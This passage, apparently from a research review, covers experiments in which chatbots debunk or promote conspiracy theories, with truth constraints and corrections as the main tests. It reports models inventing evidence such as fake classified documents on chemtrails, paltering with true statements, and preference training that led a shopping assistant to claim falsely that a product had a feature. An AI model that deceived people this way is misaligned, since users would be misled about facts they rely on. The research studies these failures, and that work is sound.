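*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run just after two shootings. The first began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Within a week of the shooting, half of Americans had heard that it was staged, and 11% believed it. The second experiment began six days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.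 The researchers analyzed data from 472 people with conspiratorial views of the Trump shooting and 1,042 with such views of the Kirk shooting.

Half of the participants talked with a version of Google's Gemini that tried to change their minds. A quarter debated cats and dogs with Gemini, and the remaining quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting, with references to news organizations such as the Associated Press and Fox News. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment compared with the chat about cats and dogs. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so reading the list lowered belief by only about one point.

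The effect is roughly half the size of the one in the 2024 study. The shortage of evidence is an obvious explanation, and in the Kirk experiment the AI denied in 34 conversations that anyone had killed him. Participants may also have started with weaker beliefs, which have less room to fall. The 2024 study required people to rate their theory at 50 or higher, while this one included people whose views an AI had classified as only "maybe" conspiratorial.

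Uneven dropout makes the comparison with the fact list less certain. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, 3 quit the unrelated chat, and nobody quit while reading the list. If people quit because the AI annoyed them, the results from those who stayed would overstate its effect. The effect remained when the researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged. Under a worst-case assumption, however, they could not rule out that the conversation did no better than the list in the Trump experiment. They could rule this out under the same assumption in the Kirk experiment, which was larger and preregistered.

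People can also doubt a conspiracy theory without trusting the official account. After the Trump shooting, the conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little. After the Kirk killing, the conversations raised trust by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat, but not clearly more than reading the list did.

The researchers also tested whether debunking one conspiracy theory made people less receptive to later ones. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, the authorities charged another man with trying to kill him. Among the 270 original believers who answered questions about the new case, those who had had a debunking conversation were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But when a gunman attacked a church in Michigan less than three weeks after Kirk's death, participants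 in the Kirk experiment who had talked to the debunking AI were about as suspicious of the official story as the other participants. They scored 3.3 points lower on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

The evidence that debunking conversations protect people against later rumors is therefore weak. These follow-ups covered new events and other theories, so they also don't show how long people kept doubting the original theory.

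### Who stayed convinced

Most believers still believe their theory after a 20% reduction. In the first 2024 experiment, 27% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of the debunking group therefore still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. In the antisemitism study, belief averaged 67 after debunking, close to the point the scale labels "probably true".

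Belief fell least among participants who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. It dropped by an average of 5.8 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 11. Belief also fell less among people with little trust in institutions or in AI than among others. Still, Costello and colleagues found no sizable group whose beliefs didn't change at all. Even among people who believed nearly all of the 15 well-known theories, belief fell by about 9 points, and belief in fraud in the 2020 election fell by about 11.

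The later studies found different effects on the firmest believers. In the antisemitism experiment, the effects were smaller for participants who believed the largest number of antisemitic theories and for those who liked Jews least. Among Republicans who believed the 2020 election was stolen, those who were surest changed their beliefs the most. These results may be compatible, since being very sure of one claim is different from having a worldview based on many.

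All the participants in these experiments were Americans who take surveys for pay. They could have lost money by stopping halfway, so they read several hundred words of chatbot counterargument that they might otherwise have closed after the first line. None of the studies recruited people through conspiracy groups or events, where members could lose friends and reputation by changing their minds. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

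The researchers' public website, debunkbot.com, gives a rough idea of who chooses to have these conversations. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from the site, which drew more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months. Most left without finishing a conversation. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of the theory they had described, 23% did not change, and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern, at 9%, was a certainty rating of 100 both before and after the conversation.

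There was no control group, so the 17% can't be attributed to the AI making things worse. People's answers drift, and some visitors were plainly joking, including those who claimed that birds aren't real. The site's visitors were also unrepresentative of the public. About 68% of those who gave a party leaned Democratic and fewer than 12% leaned Republican, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About a third of visitors asked the researchers not to use their data. Dollman regrets this most, because researchers would most like to see the reactions of people suspicious enough to refuse.

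## Why debunking conversations work

Several things could explain why, after eight minutes with a chatbot, a person says they are less sure that the CIA killed Kennedy. The facts may have convinced them, perhaps because the AI chose ones that addressed their own reasons for the belief. The AI was also polite and patient, which may have made it easier to concede points. They may have trusted a machine to be neutral when they would have suspected a person of having an agenda. Or they may have reported less confidence only because the researchers seemed to want them to.

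An AI could talk people out of true beliefs about as easily as false ones if they mostly defer to a machine they think is neutral. If they mostly respond to evidence instead, the success of counterspeech depends on the quality of its evidence.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. If belief falls just as far without a feature, that feature wasn't necessary. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned each of 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to one of eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. The baseline version closely repeated the 2024 study. The last column gives the average fall in belief, in points, from just before to just after the conversation.

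| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the AI to inform people about the evidence, with no instruction to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the AI to keep its replies as short as it could while still persuading | 137 | 13.8 |
| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
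| Adversarial | Told participants that they would be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 164 | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No Facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline. Its instructions ruled out counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason, though the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked the person to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation,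 compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Conversations without facts had about a third of the baseline effect. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline group. The paper's first version, *Just the facts*, reported no effect from this condition. The new figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but part of the decline would probably have happened without any debunking. The first experiment had no control group, and in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated. Contradicting someone without giving evidence may still have a small effect, as the bare message did in the antisemitism study.

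Rapport doesn't explain the difference. When another model rated the AI's opening messages, those in the No Facts group showed as much rapport as those in the baseline group. The Just-the-Facts messages showed far less, yet belief fell just as much. Belief tended to fall more in conversations with more rebuttal and more citing of sources and experts, but the size of the fall had no clear link with rapport or storytelling. Participants who changed their minds also mostly credited facts and logic, although people can misjudge what persuaded them.

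The two versions that changed the measurement tested whether people had come to doubt the conspiracy theory itself or only some of their evidence for it. In the 2024 study, the statement that people rated often included their own evidence, so someone might have lowered their rating after conceding that one photograph was misleading, while still believing that the moon landing was staged. But belief fell by as much when the statement left the evidence out.

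The experiment identifies what is essential better than it rules out smaller influences. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so several of the other features might each contribute a point or two. The No Facts instructions also banned reasoning along with facts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also tested only GPT-4's emotional appeals, and a skilled human counselor might do better with the same restrictions.

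### Length, dialogue and tailoring

In the political experiments, chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive, but debunking seems to depend less on the number of claims. The Concise version used about half as many words as the baseline and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, yet belief fell by slightly more. Given the margin of error, any loss of effectiveness from the shorter format is unlikely to exceed about 1.5 points. A few facts that address a person's reasons for the belief may be enough.

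A single message can achieve most of the effect of a conversation. In the second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, the full conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did. The single message, which answered the person's stated reasons, lowered it by 10.3 points more than the unrelated chat. That is about 79% of the full effect, though the true share could be anywhere from 58% to 100%. More people quit during the conversation than while reading the message, and counting those who quit as unchanged slightly narrows the gap between the two effects.

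None of these versions removed the tailoring, since even the single message answered what the person had written. The best evidence on tailoring comes from the experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings, where a list of checked facts lowered belief far less than a conversation did. The single message worked well, so dialogue alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the list also made no argument, so it differed from the conversation in more than tailoring. A cleaner test would show people a good rebuttal that the AI had written for another believer in the same theory.

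### Trust in the machine

The Overt and Adversarial versions were meant to remove the AI's appearance of neutrality, but they removed only part of it, because participants in both groups still read in the same instructions that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". A better test would change who participants think they are talking to.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 participants talk with GPT-4o, which argued against a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". For half of the participants, GPT-4o wrote in a more human style. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and neither the label nor the style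 made a significant difference.

Participants who were told their partner was an expert weren't told outright that it was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of them clearly took their partner for a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. The label also implied that the partner was both human and knowledgeable, so distrust of a human with an agenda could have canceled out respect for expertise. In Dolan's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (2025), Boissin herself cautions that the result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

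A later experiment found that the label did matter and that, contrary to its researchers' expectations, the AI reduced belief more when participants thought it was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had 554 people in the United States and Britain, selected for their negative views of COVID-19 vaccines, talk to Claude Sonnet 4 about either a pandemic conspiracy theory or an unrelated topic. Belief fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group when participants knew their partner was an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI.

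The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and the most skeptical people may also be the hardest to persuade. If those 87 had changed no more than the control group, most of the gap would disappear. Even under that pessimistic assumption, the result would not support the idea that debunking works because people think machines are neutral.

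Trust still makes some difference. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with a debunking effect about 2 points larger. People with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment that changed trust deliberately. The researchers told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the opposing party, and showed them a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to correct an economic misconception that the participant held, for instance about rent control.

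Accusing the AI of bias reduced the correction by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The accusation led people to write more and argue back more rather than disengage. An opponent can therefore weaken AI counterspeech without answering its evidence, but most of the effect remains.

### Compliance with the researchers

People who only wanted to please the researchers should have changed their beliefs most when they knew what the researchers wanted. Participants in the Overt version knew this, yet their belief fell slightly less than in the baseline. The No Facts AI also made its opinion plain, but it changed beliefs little. A wish to please can't easily explain why people would go along with an AI that cites evidence but not with one that asks them to think of the victims.

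Compliance may be a smaller problem in survey experiments than many people assume. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson, with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the results. The effect in the 2024 study also lasted two months, which is evidence against compliance, although participants could have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Compliance may account for a little of the 3.8 points in the No Facts group, but it poorly explains the other seven.

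### Information or values

An AI could fit its arguments to a person's values as well as to their reasons. *Dialogues on Democracy* compared the two approaches among Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. In the first of its two experiments, one group talked to an AI that answered the fraud claim they had described. A second group had also written about their values, and the AI had instructions to work these into its arguments without revealing that it knew them. An AI told a third group, without giving reasons, that the claim was wrong.

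Compared with that plain contradiction, the information-based conversation took 4.1 points off people's certainty about their own claim and 3.7 points off their belief that fraud had changed the result. The values-based conversation lowered them by 2.2 and 2.4 points, and neither reduction was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between the two conversations wasn't significant either. Both could use evidence, so the experiment compares evidence alone with evidence plus values, and adding values brought no measurable benefit.

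In the second experiment, the information-based conversation lowered people's certainty about their own claim by 4.4 points compared with a debate about cats and dogs. The plain contradiction had no effect on that certainty. The information-based conversation also lowered the broader belief that fraud had changed the outcome by 3.6 points compared with the cats-and-dogs debate, but it was not clearly more effective than the plain contradiction.

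These effects are much smaller than those in the 2024 study, perhaps because a stolen election matters more to a Republican's political identity than a moon landing does. According to the paper's summary, the firmest deniers changed the most, but in its supplementary models the effect didn't depend on how strongly people had believed at the start. The result in the summary is therefore weak evidence that committed partisans are easier to persuade, but it doesn't suggest that they can't be persuaded.

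### Whether need makes people unreachable

Many psychologists explain conspiracy beliefs by the needs they serve. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) groups these needs into understanding the world, feeling safe and in control, and thinking well of oneself and one's group. Costello and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if people hold a belief because they want it to be true, it should be "virtually impossible" to change it with facts alone.

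Psychological needs do seem to play some part in who believes conspiracy theories. *Reasons to believe*, a pooled analysis of 279 studies with 137,406 participants, found correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 between these needs and conspiracy beliefs, which account for only 2% or 3% of the differences in belief between people. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* followed New Zealanders for three years. Its researchers wrote in the NZ Herald that people who lacked a sense of belonging were more likely to believe conspiracy theories later.

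But the beliefs don't seem to meet those needs very well. In the New Zealand study, stronger conspiracy beliefs were followed by a weaker sense of belonging and control, and Douglas and her colleagues had already concluded that such theories may be "more appealing than satisfying". Evidence can also weaken a belief that someone first adopted because of a need. A lonely man may first hear about 9/11 theories from people who welcome him, but believe them partly because he thinks burning fuel can't weaken steel. A chatbot can answer that claim even if he remains lonely.

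*Just the Facts* tested whether beliefs with social support resist correction. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their worldview, the effect was 9.8 points, compared with 14.7 for everyone else. Neither social support nor importance reliably reduced the effect, but the estimates were lower in both cases, and the 2024 study also found weaker effects for the most important beliefs. A person's need for a belief may make it harder, but not impossible, to change.

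Evidence can also affect beliefs closely tied to party. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found that factual information raised Republicans' confidence in American elections by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, including among the politically engaged. The effect was still there two weeks later, after the 2024 election. The election fraud conversations had a much smaller effect, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, perhaps partly because the two studies asked different questions.

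The need account is more convincing for people whose beliefs tie them to a family, religion or political group. Kerem Oktar, quoted in Nautilus, calls this kind of belief a "functional belief" and argues that information alone shouldn't have a large, lasting effect on it. Participants in the experiments reported whether their friends and family agreed with the theory, but not what they would lose by disagreeing with them, so his objection remains largely untested.

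### Consequences for counterspeech and restriction

Because debunking conversations persuade mainly through evidence, AI counterspeech doesn't need emotional pressure or hidden tailoring. A health ministry could instruct its chatbot to explain the evidence on vaccines and never try to persuade, and the chatbot would probably lose little of its effect. The ministry could also be open about its aim. In the British political experiment, disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved its effect, while in *Just the Facts* there is at least a 97% probability that the Overt version kept half or more of the baseline effect. The notices and subjects differed, so the comparison is rough, but disclosure may weaken evidence against a false belief less than it weakens a one-sided political case.

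Counterspeech depends on accuracy, because a confident mistake may persuade people as well as a fact would. An opponent can also use the same method. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can argue people into believing conspiracy theories, and invented facts can serve that purpose as well as real ones.

A ban on emotional manipulation would not stop a chatbot from calmly citing made-up statistics. A requirement to be truthful would, provided developers can make models follow it.

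## Truthfulness rules and later corrections tested in one experiment

An instruction to be truthful can make an AI much worse at arguing for a conspiracy theory while leaving it about as good at arguing against one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a series of four studies with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. In the first studies, participants who had heard the case for the theory were then told that the AI had misled them, and a second AI corrected its claims. The series therefore tests a restriction and a form of counterspeech on the same kind of belief.

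The paper's first version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered three studies with 2,724 people. The July 2026 version added a fourth study, on newer models, and slightly revised some earlier estimates.

### How the studies worked

For this experiment, the researchers looked for people who were unsure about a theory. Participants in the 2024 debunking study already believed their theories, which left little room for an AI to strengthen their belief. Testing debunking on believers and promotion on skeptics would not have been a fair comparison, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

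Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. An AI screened these answers and gave people who seemed to have made up their minds one more try. Participants then rated a one-sentence summary of the theory, their focal belief, on the usual 100-point scale. The researchers kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it.

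Participants knew they would be talking to an AI assistant. They could send it up to ten messages or stop after two, and afterwards they rated the theory again.

An AI arguing for the truth might have an advantage, because true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. On the other hand, an AI that ignores the truth can choose whatever argument sounds best, including one it has made up.

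### Equal effects in both directions

The first study used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The second used OpenAI's standard GPT-4o with nearly identical instructions, which allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The third used the standard model with a truth constraint. In the table, accuracy is the average score out of 100 that an automated fact-checker gave the AI's claims.

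| Study | Model | People | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | Accuracy when arguing for | Accuracy when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 818 | +4.55 | about −11 | 90 | 91 |

Without the constraint, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The standard model, which has OpenAI's safeguards, argued for the theories as readily as the version without them, and its persuasive effect was not significantly smaller.

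One participant initially rated the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behavior at 49. The AI cited supposed classified documents and claimed that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminum and strontium in the air. By the end, the participant rated the theory at 99 and wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". The correction later lowered their rating to 10. Few participants' ratings changed nearly as much.

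Debunking and promotion had similar average effects, but in Study 1 debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 8% that far. Promotion more often produced small increases, persuading many people that there might be something to the theory, whereas debunking persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

Results also varied by subject. Promotion raised belief in COVID-19 theories by 20.5 points, and debunking lowered it by 17.5. For theories about manipulated American elections, promotion raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by only 5.6. The last figure is very uncertain because only 56 people chose an election theory. The real effect could have been anything from a fall of 18.5 points to a rise of 7.3.

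None of the studies had a control group without a persuasive conversation, which weakens the claim that the two effects are equal. In Study 1, the two groups ended nearly 26 points further apart than they began, and random assignment makes it very likely that the conversations caused this gap. But if people's ratings would have fallen by 2 points anyway, promotion really added about 16 points and debunking removed about 10. The evidence is therefore stronger that an AI can change people's ratings substantially in either direction than that it changes them equally in both.

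Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found little natural advantage for the truth. They asked people tricky questions about physics, probability and logic, each with a correct answer, and then had an AI argue against each person's answer. In their first experiment, with 123 students, GPT-4.5 persuaded people 82% of the time when the answer it argued for was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance. The students had little confidence on these questions to begin with.

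In a later experiment, participants were mostly very sure of their answers. GPT-5 succeeded in 78% of conversations when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Human persuaders succeeded in 65% when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. AI may be better than people at arguing convincingly when it is wrong, but the experiment was too small to establish that being right helps AI less than it helps people.

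### How people felt about the AI that misled them

Participants in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first study liked the promoting AI better. They rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it less adversarial, but rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. Study 2 had much the same pattern. The July version's pooled summary of the ratings conflicts with the results of the separate studies, so the separate results are safer to use.

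The researchers suggest the difference arose because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoting AI agreed with their suspicions while the debunking AI had to contradict them. Invented evidence may also seem fresher than a familiar rebuttal. Whatever the reason, if a company judged its chatbot by how much users liked and trusted it, these scores would not show that the chatbot was misleading them, and the company might even prefer the misleading version.

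### What the truth constraint changed

In Study 3, the researchers told GPT-4o to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence", both when promoting and when debunking. The instruction barely affected debunking, which still lowered belief by about 11 points. Promotion raised belief by only 4.55 points, less than half its effect in Study 2.

Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of promotion conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, according to the paper's first version, as much as it did with deliberate debunking. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often begun by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it presented accurate facts.

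The model was also less persuasive when it did comply. Conversations raised belief by 4.55 points on average overall, and about 15% of them lowered it by 14, so the others must have raised it by about 8. The averages in the first version of the paper make sense only if 67% of the Study 2 effect remained in these other conversations, although that version describes the change as a 67% reduction. On these figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the total drop, and the model's failures to comply account for the rest.

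A model that follows the truthfulness rule but still argues for the theory keeps about two-thirds of its ability to mislead. The rest of the rule's benefit depends on the model arguing against the theory instead, which its developer may not have intended and a different model might not do.

Truth had some advantage once the constraint was in place. Some theories are easier to defend with facts than others, so the researchers separately analyzed those for which the constrained model would argue either side. Debunking still had a larger effect than arguing for the theories, by 3.2 points (uncertainty range 0.2 to 6.1).

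The comparison between Studies 2 and 3 is weaker than the comparisons within each study because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the constrained or unconstrained model and did not preregister Study 3. Differences between the two groups of participants could have contributed to the drop, but they probably don't explain most of it, because debunking worked about equally well in both studies.

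It is less clear why compliant conversations became less persuasive. The loss of false claims is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the right one, because the most accurate conversations were already persuasive. In the quarter of promotion conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The Study 1 figure is almost the same as that study's overall average, which fits the finding from the political experiments that false claims add little to persuasion beyond increasing the number of claims.

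The instruction may have changed more than the accuracy of individual claims. A model told to be logical as well as persuasive could add caveats, mention the official explanation or stop short of its most sweeping conclusions. The accuracy scores would barely reflect these changes. The most accurate conversations may also have dealt with theories with more real evidence behind them, which would have made those conversations persuasive anyway.

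The truthfulness constraint is useful for debunking too. When allowed to lie, the debunking AI in Study 1 averaged 79 for accuracy, and 10% of its claims scored below 40. Evidently, an AI arguing for a true conclusion will use bad evidence if its instructions allow it. The constrained debunking AI scored 91 and was roughly as effective, so a health ministry or fact-checking group would lose little by forbidding its chatbot to exaggerate.

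### Misleading people with true statements

A model constrained by truthfulness rules can still palter, which means to mislead with true statements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, give the example of an AI that recommends an investment fund by truthfully citing its strong past returns, but omits that the fund is very risky. An AI could promote the chemtrails theory in a similar way. It could describe the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, which were real, and ask what else the government might be willing to do, without mentioning that nothing connects those experiments to the trails behind aircraft.

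Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think the constrained AI kept some of its effect by using true statements in misleading arguments. Their fact-checker could not catch this because it examined each claim separately, and a true statement about MK Ultra remains true when it is used to mislead. Human fact-checkers would have the same difficulty if they flagged only individual claims.

Models seem to palter, or mislead with true statements, mainly when they can't lie. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, where the AI was allowed to make false statements, only 1.4% of conversations contained paltering but no false statements. A rule against lying would therefore remove much of what an unrestrained AI does to mislead people, but the remaining deception would be harder to find. The judges in those experiments agreed with one another less about paltering than about any other kind of deception they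 looked for.

Liang and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked people to identify paltering and three related faults, including vague qualifiers and unsupported claims, in AI replies. The people barely agreed with one another, although an AI judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases. Burtell and Woodside preferred a broad truthfulness standard that would prohibit paltering as well as falsehood. This disagreement is a serious obstacle to such a standard, because a regulator could hardly penalize a company for a fault that reasonable people can't agree is there.

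Ordinary training can also make models less truthful. Developers commonly use people's ratings of a model's replies to train it further, which rewards replies that people like. Liang and colleagues studied the effect on shopping assistants built from two small open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. In one test, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature, and the assistant had information that the cheapest product lacked it. After this training, the rate at which the Llama 3 assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

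When the researchers compared the assistant's claims about the products with its own estimates of what was true, they found that it had largely stopped basing the claims on those estimates, rather than simply becoming confused. The training also made paltering more frequent and more harmful to the customer's decisions. These models are old and small, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction more directly than a careful developer would. Still, a developer that wants truthfulness as a trained habit may need more than a sentence in the instructions to offset the effects of its own training.

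### Who applies the constraint

The research organization FAR.AI, some of whose staff worked on the conspiracy studies, calls the truth constraint "an easy way to shift the balance towards truth" in its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*. The researchers could add it easily because they wrote the chatbot's instructions, but someone writing instructions for a propaganda chatbot would have no reason to include it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues acknowledge this and present Study 3 as a proof of concept rather than a defense against determined misuse.

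The constraint would affect such an operator only if the developer built it into the model in a way that a customer's instructions could not override. Study 4 gives some idea of whether developers have done this. The researchers told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied and promoted falsehoods. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince.

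GPT-5.2's response was more useful than a plain refusal, which would have left participants as unsure as before. It gave them a debunking conversation about as effective as the ones GPT-4o gave when the researchers asked for them. An operator who tried to run a conspiracy chatbot on GPT-5.2 would have spread corrections instead. OpenAI's older GPT-4o did not do this without a truth constraint, so a developer can evidently change this behavior between models. The test can't show whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 specifically to do this or whether the behavior came from more general training in honesty.

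This approach has drawbacks. A model that argues against every conspiracy theory would sometimes deny a real conspiracy. A novelist who wanted a convincing speech for a paranoid character, or a teacher preparing an exercise on propaganda, might get a lecture instead. An operator could also avoid GPT-5.2's behavior by switching to one of the other three models.

The results for Claude are a little surprising because recent Claude models refuse other kinds of persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier test with newer models and found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme harms such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. Anthropic's training against persuasion on the most dangerous subjects had apparently not carried over to conspiracy theories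 as of Opus 4.6. Anthropic may have intended this, since arguing for a moon landing conspiracy theory is much less dangerous than recruiting for a terrorist group.

### Correcting people after the AI has misled them

The corrections in Studies 1 and 2 worked very well. After the promoting AI had finished and participants had rated their belief again, they saw a notice that the AI might have given them false information, and had to answer questions to show they understood this. A second AI then rebutted each false claim from the first conversation in detail.

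Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2. Both drops were larger than the rise the promoting AI had caused, so people finished roughly 6 and 3 points below their starting level, respectively. People who had only a debunking conversation finished further below theirs, by about 12 or 13 points.

This is good evidence that beliefs an AI has just created are not especially hard to dislodge, but weaker evidence that corrections would work as well outside the laboratory. The correcting AI had the complete transcript of the first conversation and the instructions behind it, so it could answer the specific claims made there. An independent chatbot would have neither unless the user pasted the conversation in, and someone who now believes in chemtrails has little reason to do that.

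The correction was also compulsory and came within minutes, before anyone had time to repeat the theory to a friend, look for more support or begin to think of it as their own opinion. The researchers had good ethical reasons not to leave hundreds of people believing things that an AI had made up. But because they corrected every group, the studies can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted or how well a correction would work after a month.

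The announcement itself may have caused much of the correction's effect. Participants learned from the researchers, an authority they had reason to believe, that the AI had deceived them. Some may have lowered their ratings before the second AI offered any evidence. Others may have felt that the study now had a right answer. A better design would separate the effects of the announcement and the rebuttal by giving some people only the first and others only the second.

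Jones and colleagues give a reason to think that the announcement mattered. In one of their experiments, an AI talked to each person about several questions and then argued for a false answer to one more. Among people whose AI had been wrong on every earlier question, 21% accepted the new falsehood if they had been told the correct answer after each earlier conversation, compared with 48% if they had not. Among people who were not told the correct answers, an AI that had always been right persuaded 38%. They therefore trusted the AI that had always been wrong at least as much, although the difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.

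People can therefore quickly learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but they mostly need someone else to tell them that it was wrong. The researchers in the conspiracy studies told participants immediately, but a person who asks a chatbot about chemtrails in ordinary use may never find out.

### Beliefs and posts

False beliefs do more damage if people pass them on, so Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also used mock social media posts to see what participants might share about their theory. Debunking changed the posts far more than promotion did, even though the two had changed belief by similar amounts.

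The belief changes in Study 1 may help to explain this. Promotion mostly produced modest increases, and someone who moves from 50 to 64 still has serious doubts and little basis for declaring the belief in public. Debunking more often changed people's beliefs by 40 points or more, enough to change what they would want to post. Reputation could also play a part. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, which argues that most people avoid sharing fake news because it would hurt their reputation. Someone newly half-convinced of a conspiracy theory might therefore keep quiet, while someone who has just learned that it is false risks much less by saying so.

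If the result holds for real posts, a chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories in private may spread them less widely than the changes in belief suggest, and debunking may do more good than those changes suggest. The limited spread would not help the person who has been misled. A patient who comes to believe that doctors are hiding a cure, for example, can act on that belief without posting about it.

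However, nobody published the posts, so participants risked nothing by writing them. There is some evidence that such answers are informative, since a 2020 study by Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand found that people's stated willingness to share political news articles correlated with actual sharing on Twitter. But a correlation across articles doesn't show that an intervention that changes hypothetical posts will change real ones to the same degree. The petition experiments are another reason for caution, because the conversations that changed attitudes most did not clearly change behavior most. Still, the participant whose chemtrails rating went to 99 and who called on everyone to stand up might well have posted something if the correction had not come first.

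## Fact-checks, Community Notes and chatbot answers on public posts

Anyone can answer a false claim in a public post, and other readers may see the answer. Professional fact-checkers did much of this work for years, but platforms have since handed a lot of it to volunteers. On X, AI now does a large share. Bots write more than half of the notes that appear under misleading posts. People who doubt a post can also ask the chatbot Grok about it, and they usually get a reply in about a minute.

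### What ordinary fact-checks achieve

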